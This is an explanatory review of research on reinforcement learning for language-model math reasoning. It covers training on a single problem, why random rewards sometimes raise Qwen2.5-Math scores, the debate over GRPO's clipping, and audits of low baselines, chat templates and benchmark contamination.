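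Wang and colleagues think the model keeps making those mistakes because of the entropy term. Without it, the model improved little after about step 150. They conjecture that the entropy term makes the model try new ways of writing solutions, and that the reward removes the ones that make it fail a problem it can already solve. They leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

The model eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts, its answers to the sail problem began to mix the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages. At step 1,860 it still scored 74 percent on MATH-500, with readable answers.

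### How much information one problem's reward carries

A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$, the average number of bits per graded rollout is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.08 bit at $p = 0.99$. It is about 0.34 bit at 6.3 percent, the rate at which the base model answered 12.8.

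With 1,024 rollouts per step, the reward supplies at most about 345 bits of information in the first step and 83 bits in a step at 99 percent success. At the lower rate, the 1,440 steps between step 100 and step 1,540 could supply about 119,000 bits. Training on a single problem removes the variety of problems but can still provide a great deal of feedback, because the model attempts the problem over a million times and the checker grades every attempt.

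However, all that feedback repeats one fact, the label. Anyone who knows the label and the rule for reading an answer can grade every rollout, so the rewards contain no other information about mathematics. Based only on the base model's 128 samples, 12.8 has a probability of about 1 in 16 of being the label, so learning that it is provides about 4 bits of information. Four bits can't contain the methods that doubled the average score on six benchmarks, so those methods must have already been in the model or been easy to develop from what was there.

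Another result supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a solution written by the model into the prompt, without any training. The average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 22.4 to 37.4 percent, most of the way to the 40.2 percent it reached through training. The 1.5B model averaged only 25.5 percent with the prompt, compared with 35.0 percent after training.

The reward still matters, because those 4 bits are enough to grade a million rollouts. The content of those rollouts also matters. When Wang and colleagues cut the sail problem down to its last step, "Calculate $\sqrt[3]{2048}$", the average reached only 30.0 percent, barely above the average with the format reward. They suggest that the full problem works better because the model has to write out more reasoning to solve it.

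### Removing loss terms and changing the label

Wang and colleagues also changed the sail problem's label and removed parts of the loss. Only the policy-gradient term uses the reward. The KL term is the drift penalty, and weight decay pulls the model's parameters slightly towards zero. The scores below are each run's best on each test.

| Terms in the loss | Label | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
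|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Policy gradient | 12.8 | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay | 12.8 | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay, KL | 12.8 | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| Policy gradient, entropy | 12.8 | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| All four | 12.8 | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Weight decay, KL | 12.8 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Weight decay, KL, entropy | 12.8 | 65.4 | 7.1 |
| Entropy | 12.8 | 63.4 | 8.8 |
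| All four | 12.7 | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| All four | 4 | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| All four | 929725 | 64.4 | 9.6 |

(The first row is above 36.0 percent mostly because the training software saves the model in a different number format, which moves the untrained score to 39.6.)

Weight decay and KL made little difference, although no run tested either one alone. Wang and colleagues were checking for *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later begins to generalize. Grokking depends heavily on weight decay, so they conclude that their result is not grokking.

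The policy-gradient term alone produced most of the gain. By itself, this isn't evidence that the gain came from the information in the reward, since a random reward acts on the model through the same term. The entropy term alone, with no reward, took the model to 63.4 percent within 20 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that this too is mostly a format gain. As training continued, the output became random and accuracy fell to zero. With the policy-gradient term included, training could continue for well over a thousand steps.

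The last three rows are more informative because only the label changes. The model never produced 929725, so no rollout earned a reward and the policy-gradient term had no effect. The result was therefore close to that of the run with only weight decay, KL and entropy. The model did sometimes answer 4, and with that label it learned to give this wrong answer consistently. Its best MATH-500 score was 57.0 percent, about 7 points lower than with 929725 and 18 points lower than with 12.8. Which answer was rewarded clearly mattered here, but whether the label was 12.7 or 12.8 made no real difference, even though the base model gave one of those answers about nine times as often as the other.

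Wrong labels had a milder effect in the larger dataset. Wang and colleagues replaced a share of the 1,209 labels with wrong numbers close to the right ones. With 60 percent of the labels wrong, the average fell only from 35.9 to 34.6 percent. This fits the one-problem result, because a problem gives no reward signal when no rollout matches its label, and more than 480 correctly labelled problems remained. With 90 percent wrong, the average was 31.2 percent, below the 35.0 percent from the sail problem alone. About 120 correctly labelled problems still remained, which should have been enough. Some of the wrong labels were probably close enough to the right answers that the model sometimes gave them, and rewarding those answers did harm.

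### Later experiments with one or a few problems

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, repeated the experiment on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on physics, chemistry, biology and other subjects as well as mathematics. They trained the model separately on each of seven natural problems. Six of the problems each raised mathematics accuracy from 20.4 percent to between 36.3 and 38.8 percent, about the same as the full MATH training set (37.2 percent). Average accuracy over eight subject areas rose from 6.4 percent to between 27.6 and 29.2 percent, well above the 19.5 percent from the full set. The seventh, a geometry problem, lowered mathematics accuracy to 15.5 percent.

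Training on one prealgebra problem also raised scores outside mathematics, from 5.1 to 51.7 percent in biology, but most of this improvement can hardly be new reasoning about biology. The base model's 5.1 percent is below what guessing would give on multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, so the model must often have failed to give a readable answer. Putting the same problem and its solution in the prompt raised the biology score to 40.3 percent without any training.

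A less favourable replication comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem without the entropy term and compared it with ordinary GRPO at equal numbers of rollouts. One problem was ahead at 5,000 rollouts, with an average of 37.5 percent against 27.8, and the two were level at 30,000. At 250,000, the one-problem run had stalled at 43.6 percent while ordinary GRPO reached 49.6. (Their average includes an easier benchmark, so it isn't comparable with that of Wang and colleagues.)

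Zhang and colleagues attribute the stall to training on a single problem. The missing entropy term is at least as likely a cause, because Wang and colleagues saw progress nearly stop without it. Their Llama results don't help decide between the two explanations, because five of the six one-problem scores are identical to those listed for another method, which suggests a copying error.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on a single problem worked on tasks where the model was already strong but gave minimal gains on hard logic puzzles.

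The number of problems needed seems to depend on the training recipe. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with ordinary GRPO, training on 8 problems gave an average score of 44.0 percent, hardly better than training on one, while 16 problems gave 48.4 percent and all 1,209 gave 49.6 percent. The mix of problems may also matter. In *Learning from Less* (2026), models trained on small sets of easy tasks improved on harder ones, but training on sets of mixed difficulty was up to five times as sample-efficient.

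## Theories of how a random reward can change a model

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when a coin toss decided every reward, even though a coin toss contains no information about mathematics. Shao and colleagues think GRPO's clip caused the gain. They argue that it makes random updates reinforce whatever the model already does most often. Chen and colleagues ran the experiment with and without the clip, got roughly the opposite result, and concluded that the clip can't be responsible. Judging between them requires knowing what random rewards would do without a clip.

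### The expected push towards correct answers

Suppose that $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts for a problem are correct. Let $a$ be the chance that a correct rollout earns the reward and $b$ the chance that an incorrect one does, so that $J = a - b$. Leaving out the division by $\sigma$ for the moment, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, which on average is $(n_c a + (G-n_c)b)/G$. Subtracting this from $a$ and from $b$ gives the expected advantages:

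$$\mathbb{E}[A_i \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{G-n_c}{G}\,J \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[A_i \mid \text{incorrect}] = -\frac{n_c}{G}\,J$$

Added up over all the correct rollouts, the expected push towards correct answers is

$$S = J\,\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

The average push depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their difference, so a lenient checker and a strict one with the same $J$ give the same average push. With 12 of 16 rollouts correct, a perfect checker gives each correct rollout +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75, so $S = 3$. On average, a checker with $J = 0.7$ gives 2.1, a coin toss gives 0, and an inverted checker gives −3.

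*Checking the Checkers* writes $J$ as 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. It notes that the scaling by $J$ is exact for these simple advantages and that dividing by $\sigma$ adds another factor.

Even with that factor, a random reward gives every rollout an expected advantage of zero. Each rollout has the same chance of being rewarded, so all rollouts in a group have the same expected advantage, and it must be zero because the group's advantages always sum to zero. This holds for any probability of reward.

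A high share of correct rollouts does not by itself explain how random rewards change a model. Most of the rewards then go to correct answers, but Shao and colleagues point out that most of the penalties do too. With 12 of 16 rollouts correct, a fair coin on average rewards six correct rollouts and two wrong ones, and penalises six correct and two wrong.

### Random walks and the choice of seed

Individual updates can be large even when they average to zero. Chen and colleagues calculate that with a fair coin and 16 rollouts, the average absolute value of the advantage is about 0.967. With a perfect checker and 12 correct rollouts, it is 0.866. The random reward therefore produces slightly larger updates from individual rollouts than the real one does, but coin flips determine their direction.

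A training run with random rewards and no other bias is therefore a random walk. After $n$ independent steps of equal size, a random walk is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ steps from where it started. Shao and colleagues' main runs have 300 training steps with eight gradient updates each, or 2,400 updates in all. A random walk of that length would end up about as far from its start as 49 updates in a single direction. That may be far enough to change how a model writes its answers.

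Two runs that differ only in their *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator, can reach quite different accuracies. The average over many seeds estimates the effect of random-reward training. The best seed can only show that some sequence of uninformed updates can produce high accuracy, and its result will look good even if the average effect is zero. If final accuracy is normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of six runs will on average be about 12.7 points above the mean.

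Picking the best run also lets the correct answers influence the result. Suppose a researcher saves 30 checkpoints (copies of the model) in each of six runs and reports the one with the highest test score. The random rewards make the 180 models vary without regard to the correct answers, but the researcher uses those answers to choose among them, and that choice can carry up to $\log_2 180 \approx 7.5$ bits of information.

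Shao and colleagues avoid the simplest form of the problem by reporting accuracy at the end of training, smoothed over ten steps, rather than the highest accuracy reached during training. Their main random-reward result is also hard to attribute to a lucky seed, because runs with four different reward probabilities all improved. So if the gain is real and repeatable, something must give the walk a direction.

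### How the clip could favour common behaviour

The clip is an obvious candidate because it treats positive and negative advantages differently. With a clip ratio of 0.2, it removes the gradient from rewarded tokens whose probability has already risen by 20 percent and from penalised tokens whose probability has already fallen by 20 percent.

Shao and colleagues' trainer uses each set of rollouts in eight batches. The first update changes the model, so the probabilities of some tokens in the second batch have changed by the time the trainer uses them. The rewards for those tokens are still independent of that change. The table shows what happens to a token on average, depending on the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the rollout.

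| Ratio | Push if the advantage is positive | Push if the advantage is negative | Average push under a random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | up | none | up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | up | down | zero |
| Above 1.2 | none | down | down |

Within the clipping limits, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average. Outside them, clipping removes the pushes that would move the probability further from its old value, but not those that move it back. The average update therefore pulls these tokens towards their old probabilities.

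Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favours common tokens because its limits are proportional to each token's old probability. A token that had probability 0.02 gets a net downward push once it rises above 0.024. For a token that had probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it never gets that downward push. It can still fall below its lower limit of 0.68, but the net push there is upward. They conclude that clipping holds back rare tokens while leaving common ones free to grow, and that over many updates the model concentrates on what it already tended to do.

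This gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The clip can slow the growth of rare behaviour but not prevent it, because each new set of rollouts resets the limits around the model's current probabilities. For example, a token whose probability starts at 0.02 and rises by 20 percent with every set would pass 0.65 after 20 sets.

Concentrating a model on its common behaviour helps only if that behaviour is good. Clipping would act on every model, but Shao and colleagues argue that only the Qwen2.5-Math models have a common habit worth amplifying, their use of Python. This would explain why random rewards fail on other models, although the explanation requires identifying the habit separately for each model.

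### Removing the clip in three ways

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with clipping disabled in three different ways. They deleted the clip from the loss, used all 1,024 rollouts in a single update, or collected only enough rollouts for one update at a time. In the last two versions, the clip is still in the code but has no effect because the trainer takes only one step on each set of rollouts.

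With the clip, accuracy rose by about 21 points and Python became more common. None of the three versions without the clip reproduced this over 650 steps. The average probability the model gave the tokens in its rollouts also rose with the clip and stayed about level without it, as the theory predicts.

However, when the runs were repeated with other seeds, results varied greatly among those with the clip removed from the loss, and some reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues report no meaningful improvement on average without the clip and consistent gains with it. They suggest that the unclipped runs sometimes reinforce a useful pattern by chance.

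The two versions with changed batch sizes were steadier, but they are weak controls. Their scores may have stayed flat because training barely changed the models. They make one update per training step where the standard recipe makes eight, so their 650 steps contain as many updates as about 81 standard steps. The standard random-reward run improves slowly, and its 15.6-point gain at step 150 came after 1,200 updates. A random walk with an eighth as many steps covers only about 35 percent of the distance. The version with 1,024 rollouts per update also averages out more of the noise.

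That leaves the version with the clip deleted from the loss as the fair comparison. Its evidence for the theory is a difference in averages between two sets of runs, and the results vary widely within one of the sets. Shao and colleagues were rightly cautious in June 2025, writing that other factors might contribute and leaving the exact mechanism to future work. But they present the clipping bias as the explanation in the abstracts of their February 2026 revision and the ICML version.

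### Other algorithms and a problem without language

If the update rule gives the random walk its direction, an algorithm without GRPO's shortcuts should not change accuracy. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Heuristics Considered Harmful* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four algorithms.

Of the four algorithms, PPO and GRPO use a clip, while RLOO and REBEL do not. RLOO subtracts from each reward the average reward of the *other* rollouts in the group, which gives $G/(G-1)$ times the simple advantage used at the start of this section. Its updates are unbiased estimates of the direction in which expected reward increases fastest. REBEL trains the model so that the difference between two answers' changes in likelihood matches the difference between their rewards.

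RLOO and REBEL raised accuracy with ground-truth rewards but barely changed it with random rewards. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably with random rewards, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

Oertell and colleagues then turned to a standard toy problem without language, the two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs. Both options were equally good on average. GRPO developed a preference for whichever option the agent was more likely to choose at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from 1992, did not.

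The bandit is the best support for the idea that GRPO can favour common behaviour even when the reward does not, because it involves no Python, no pretraining, and no benchmark that could have leaked. It does not show that this bias is large enough to matter in a language model, where each update affects thousands of tokens and clipping acts on few of them.

The language-model results are harder to fit with Shao and colleagues' account. If the clip steadily moved Qwen2.5-Math-7B towards Python, accuracy should rise with most seeds, but one rise and one fall look more like a random walk. The comparison between algorithms also doesn't isolate the clip, because RLOO lacks both the clip and the division by $\sigma$. With a fair-coin reward, $\sigma$ is about 0.5, so dividing by it roughly doubles every advantage. Unless the optimiser or the learning rate compensates, GRPO takes larger random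 steps than RLOO, and larger steps alone would make its results vary more.

### The case against the clip

Chen and colleagues kept GRPO and tested the clip directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with the clip and several times without it, using rewards decided by a fair coin flip and settings from Shao and colleagues' experiment.

The clip affected about 0.1 percent of tokens on average and never more than 0.2 percent during training.

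Chen and colleagues also derived a bound on how much the clip could matter when it is active so rarely. They split the clipped objective for a rollout into a *raw* part, which is the objective without the clip, and a *correction*, which is the change the upper limit makes. For rollouts of 4,096 tokens, with the clip active on 0.1 percent of tokens and the learning rate used in training, the average size of the raw part is at least 17.15 times that of the correction. They conclude that the clip provides no meaningful learning signal.

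This conclusion is stronger than the bound allows.

The bound can't settle the matter because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under a random reward, the raw part is positive as often as it is negative, so it averages zero, whereas Shao and colleagues argue that the clip's effect leans the same way each time. A small steady effect eventually overtakes a large random one, because the steady effect grows with the number of updates and the random one only with the square root of that number. If the raw part were 17 times larger and the clip's effect always pointed the same way, the clip's effect would catch up after about $17^2 \approx 290$ updates, and a 300-step run has 2,400. The true ratio may be well above 17, and the clip's effect surely doesn't point the same way every time, so it may never catch up.

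The training runs are better evidence. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without the clip and sometimes declined with it. Chen and colleagues also tried stricter clip ratios of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended at about 70 percent accuracy whatever the ratio. If the clip caused the gain, changing its strength should probably have changed the result. Most runs still improved with groups of 8 rollouts instead of 16, but they varied more.

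The clip did affect policy entropy, which fell throughout training with the clip and rose without it. This agrees with Shao and colleagues' finding that the clip makes the model's usual tokens more probable. Both groups therefore accept that the clip concentrates the model's output, but they disagree about whether this concentration raises accuracy.

An earlier formula for entropy predicts no change at all under random rewards, because it keeps only effects proportional to the step size $\eta$, and those cancel. Chen and colleagues calculate the next term, which is proportional to $\eta^2$. For an unclipped model choosing between two options with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, the expected change in entropy has the opposite sign to

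$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.65$ this is about 0.81, so entropy falls. At $\beta = 0.9$ it is about −0.76, so entropy rises. The sign changes at about 0.176 and 0.824, so random updates tend to make a very one-sided choice less one-sided. Chen and colleagues estimated $\Phi$ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training problems and found it was negative for 358, which fits the rising entropy in the unclipped runs.

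A rise or fall in entropy did not determine whether accuracy improved. Accuracy improved in unclipped runs while entropy rose. Clipped training on past AIME problems, which are harder than the DeepScaleR mix, reduced entropy, but accuracy fluctuated without improving much. When a model usually gets the problems wrong, concentrating probability on fewer outputs can apparently strengthen wrong answers as easily as right ones.

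### Why the two sets of runs disagree

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards reliably improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping but don't improve it on average without clipping. Chen and colleagues found that random rewards can make the same model worse with clipping and often improve it without clipping. These results contradict each other, even though both groups used the same model, training problems, learning rate, group size and clip ratio.

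Chen and colleagues say that only the prompt differed, and that the earlier experiment left out the instruction to put the final answer in a box. But Shao and colleagues say they used the official Qwen2.5-Math prompt, which contains that instruction. The exact wording may still have differed, because Chen and colleagues used the default prompt of verl, a training framework. That could matter because this model is very sensitive to prompts.

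The batches may also have differed. Both papers give a batch size of 128, which in Shao and colleagues' paper is the number of rollouts in one gradient update. If it was the number of problems in the other experiment, the number of updates per set of rollouts could have been different. That number determines how far token probabilities drift before the clip applies to them.

Oertell and colleagues' experiment is further from both. According to Chen and colleagues, it used MATH for training, a learning rate one fifth as high, batches of 64, and a limit of 1,024 tokens per rollout. Such a short limit cuts off some answers, and the lower learning rate shortens the random walk.

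Chance could explain part of the disagreement even if the set-ups were identical. If 80 percent of clipped runs improve, all six runs in a set of six would improve about 26 percent of the time, and at least two would fail to improve about 34 percent of the time. One group could easily see consistent gains while the other saw mixed results. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the unclipped runs, where the two groups disagree about the average, but those runs vary the most. Running a few dozen seeds with and without the clip, with the same prompt, the same number of updates and a stopping point chosen in advance, would probably resolve the disagreement.

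### Whether stronger models gain because they lose less

Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its stronger reasoning model. Without the clip, random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and accuracy collapsed. It also improved with the clip, and training stayed stable. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, improved steadily early in training on past AIME problems. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much.

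They take this as evidence that a model's strength matters more than its family or any leaked test problems. The Llama result makes it harder to argue that random rewards help only Qwen2.5-Math. Whether it rules out contamination is less clear, because the paper describes the Llama model's base and teacher as contaminated on MATH-500 in one place and the Llama family as free of reported contamination in another. Some of the gain could also come from the model finishing its answers sooner, since distilled reasoning models write long answers and these runs cut them off at 8,192 tokens.

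To explain why strong models benefit, Chen and colleagues propose a model of *reward misalignment*. They start from the total advantage that a perfect checker would give to the correct rollouts, subtract what the coin actually gives them, and call the difference the *damage*, $\Delta$. For a fair coin,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

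With 16 rollouts, the expected damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 3 when 12 are correct. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, which are therefore more likely to improve.

But the expected damage equals the push $S$ from a perfect checker, with $J = 1$. The coin removes that whole push for both models, which leaves an expected push towards correct answers of zero. The stronger model loses 3 instead of 4 because a perfect checker would have given it a push of only 3. Its smaller loss compared with ground-truth training doesn't show that it gains anything compared with no training.

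The expression is also symmetrical. A model that gets 4 of 16 rollouts right has the same expected damage as one that gets 12 right, so the total doesn't distinguish weak models from strong ones. Chen and colleagues therefore split the damage by which mistake the coin made more often in a group, rewarding wrong rollouts or failing to reward right ones. For a model that is usually right, less of the damage comes from groups where the first mistake is more common. That is true, but the split doesn't change the total, and the average push is still zero.

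The variance does fit their observation that accuracy fluctuates less in models that start near 70 percent than in models that start near 50. But the standard deviation of the damage is only about 8 percent lower at 70 percent than at 50, which seems too little to explain a visibly smoother curve. So the theory explains why random rewards might disturb a strong model slightly less, but not why they would improve it on average.

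Accuracy can rise on average even if the average movement of the parameters is zero, as long as movements in one direction help more than movements in the opposite direction hurt. For example, if half of all runs gain 20 points and the other half lose 5, the average gain is 7.5 points. This effect is of order $\eta^2$, like the change in entropy, and calculations based on the expected gradient don't include it.

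Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a plausible candidate for such an effect because its starting accuracy seems unusually easy to improve. A prompt of meaningless placeholder text raises it by 19.4 points, so an equally meaningless change to the parameters might also help. This would produce gains with or without the clip and large differences between seeds, as in Chen and colleagues' runs, but it fits poorly with Shao and colleagues' finding of no average gain without the clip. The theory also doesn't explain what in pretraining makes a model so easy to improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies this question by comparing OLMo 2 checkpoints from different stages of training. A simple test of the theory would be to add random noise to the model's parameters, changing them as much as a random-reward run does, and see whether accuracy rises.

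## Audits of contaminated benchmarks, prompts and baselines

Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.4 to 70.8 percent. This gain may not mean that the model got better at mathematics. The prompt may have made the starting score too low, and the final score may partly reflect test problems that the model saw in pretraining.

### Starting scores and the chat template

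Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including one by Shao and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues. They compared these scores with those published by Qwen's developers and with the standardised re-evaluation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). In most of the papers, the starting score was so low that the real size of the improvement was unclear. Quite a few of the trained models scored below the untrained model when it was evaluated properly. Likely causes include an unsuitable prompt, a parser that misses some answers, or too short a limit on output.

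Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and ran no new tests. They concede that the comparison isn't fully fair to papers that used no worked examples in their prompts, because some of Qwen's official scores come from prompts that include them. The re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues is a better reference, although Prabhu is an author of both analyses. In it, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 64.3 percent on MATH-500, about 15 points above Shao and colleagues' figure.

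Tests in *Reasoning or Memorization?* suggest that such a gap can come from the chat template, the fixed text and markers that chat software puts around a user's question. The untrained base model scored 50.6 percent with Qwen's official template and 72.2 percent without it. (Both runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.) The model had not been trained on the template, which seems to lower its score.

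The model solves 253 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 with the template (50.6 percent) and 361 without it (72.2 percent). Suppose that training teaches the model no mathematics, but gets it to answer as well with the template as it already does without it. A researcher who uses the template before and after training would report a gain in mathematical reasoning of 21.6 points, or 108 problems. This is close to the random-reward gain of 21.4 points, or 107 problems.

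The match is probably a coincidence, but other baselines lead to a similar conclusion. Every row of the table uses Shao and colleagues' final scores, 70.8 percent for random rewards and 78.5 percent for ground truth, and only the starting score differs. The placeholder row uses the prompt of meaningless text that they found to add 19.4 points without training.

| How the untrained model was tested | Starting score (%) | Gain from random rewards | Gain from ground truth |
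|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues' main evaluation | 49.4 | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| Chat template, greedy decoding | 50.6 | 20.2 | 27.9 |
| Standardised re-evaluation | 64.3 | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| No template, average of 16 samples | 68.5 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Placeholder text in the prompt | 68.8 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| No template, greedy decoding | 72.2 | −1.4 | 6.3 |

In the last four rows, 70 to 100 percent of the random-reward gain disappears, and 6 to 14 points of the ground-truth gain remain. These figures are rough because they mix evaluations from different groups and because the trained models might also do better with a different prompt.

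A fairer comparison tests the trained and untrained models in the same careful way, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did for three published models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. The three scored 76.5, 76.9 and 79.4 percent on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the untrained model. None of the three was trained with random rewards, so the random-reward result has still not been checked this way.

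Formatting alone could account for a good part of the template effect. In Shao and colleagues' evaluation, 78.9 percent of the untrained model's answers were in a readable format. If the unreadable ones had been right as often as the readable ones, the score would have been $49.4/0.789 \approx 62.6$ percent, a gain of 13 points, which is close to the 13.8 points that the format reward produced by step 300. This estimate is generous, since some unreadable answers probably never reached a conclusion. The rest of the increase to 72.2 percent must come from something else, perhaps from how the model solves the problem.

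The random-reward result still needs an explanation after accounting for the low baseline. Shao and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, so training did change how the model answers, even though a random reward contains no information about templates or mathematics. But it is easier to believe that uninformed updates can undo the harm done by a prompt than that they can teach mathematics.

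The gain from training on one problem also shrinks when measured against a higher baseline. Wang and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.0 percent on MATH-500 before training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs. The score after training was 73.6 percent, so the higher baseline reduces the gain from about 38 points to about 22, which is still large.

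### Noise on small tests

Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to sample the answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 points on AMC. Each model stayed the same across its runs, so this variation adds to the variation between training seeds. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computing cluster moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

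This re-evaluation did not confirm some published gains. The reported improvements for the Open-RS models, which start from a distilled 1.5B reasoning model, were 10 to 15 points on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement.

Sampling noise can't explain the random-reward gain on MATH-500, however, because the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B varied by only 0.5 points on that test. On AIME 2024, the model's single-run scores had a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Averaging over eight attempts, as Shao and colleagues did, would reduce this to about 1.3, so sampling noise is also unlikely to explain the 10.2-point random-reward gain there.

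The re-evaluation weakens the argument that random rewards work only on familiar material. That argument rests on their benefit mostly disappearing on the newer AIME 2025 problems, but the three models above show the same pattern. They gained 2.0, 10.0 and 7.3 points on AIME 2024, and 2.0, −0.9 and 0.1 points on AIME 2025. Gains that don't carry over to the newer test are therefore not specific to meaningless rewards, although ground truth had a clear advantage on AIME 2025 in Shao and colleagues' own runs.

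### Test problems that the model can complete from memory

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for contamination by giving models the beginning of each test problem and letting them continue the text. A model that has never seen a problem should rarely reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows how often models did so when given the first 60 percent of a problem.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
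|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given only 40 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2 percent of the problems exactly. Completion rates fall to zero on the two tests released after the Qwen2.5 models, as expected if the model is recalling the problems rather than guessing. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included much of MATH-500.

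It is less clear whether Qwen memorized the answers. Given 60 percent of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right answer 53.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama3.1-8B. But the Llama model answered only 1.6 percent correctly when given the whole problem, so its low score doesn't show whether it had memorized any answers. Qwen may also have remembered the question and then worked out the answer instead of recalling it. In one published example, Qwen2.5-7B restates the missing half of a problem about perfect powers and then reasons its way to the correct answer, 7.

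The template also reduces this kind of recall. Adding it lowered the share of partial problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly from 53.6 to 20.2 percent. The untrained model's high score of 72.2 percent without the template may therefore come partly from memory, and training that undoes the template's effect could restore recall along with other abilities. So the low baseline and the contamination are compatible explanations.

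A low completion rate doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the benchmark problems. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base, a later Qwen model, completed 43.6 percent of the problems, but its post-trained version completed only 7.4 percent. Post-training doesn't remove problems from the earlier training data, but it probably made the model less likely to continue a question instead of answering it.

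Contamination alone is also not enough to produce the random-reward gain. Qwen2.5-7B can complete a fifth of the MATH-500 problems, but it was one of the models that did not clearly benefit from random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

### RandomCalculation

If random rewards work by helping a model recall memorized answers, they should fail on problems that no model has seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tests this with RandomCalculation, a set of program-generated arithmetic problems. Each problem randomly combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The set has 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. The training runs used the 5-step and 10-step problems, with 700 of each for training and 300 for testing.

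One 5-step problem is

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

and its stored answer is 8586.00036544592. A model will hardly ever match so many digits, so an ordinary 0/1 reward would give it almost nothing to learn from. The correct-reward runs instead used a graded reward, which for a model's answer $a$ and the correct answer $b$ is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

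where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586, which ignores the middle term altogether, earns 0.9998. An answer of 8500 earns about 0.495, because it loses all of the half that depends on absolute error and almost none of the half that depends on relative error.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with this reward, and its score eventually exceeded the best of its 16 attempts before training. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on 5-step problems, and these gains largely disappeared on 10-step problems. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers over right ones, made performance collapse. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern but never exceeded the best of its own 16 attempts before training.

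*Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that the gains on MATH-500 come mainly from contamination rather than strong mathematical ability. Its experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it changes much more than whether the model has seen the problems.

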